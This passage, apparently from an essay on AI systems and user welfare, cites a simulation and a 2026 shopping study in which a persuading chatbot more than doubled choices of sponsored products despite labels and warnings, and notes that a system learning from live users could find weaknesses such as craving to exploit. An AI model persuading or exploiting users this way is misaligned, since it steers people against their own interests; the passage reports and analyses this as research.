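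Changing the system's goal has the most direct support. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, two systems with identical knowledge left users at −2.4 and +3 because they had different goals. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar contrast with real shoppers. When a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 55.5% did, although the products carried a "Sponsored" label and the researchers had warned people about the promotion. Shoppers in this group valued what they chose at least as much as shoppers in the groups without persuasion, so the experiment shows that the chatbot influenced choices, but not that it harmed shoppers.

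A system must infer what is good for a smoker before it can aim for it, and inferring this from behaviour requires a model of craving. A developer could build that model from past records and test the inferred goal before letting the system learn from live users, whose reactions would show it which weaknesses it could exploit.
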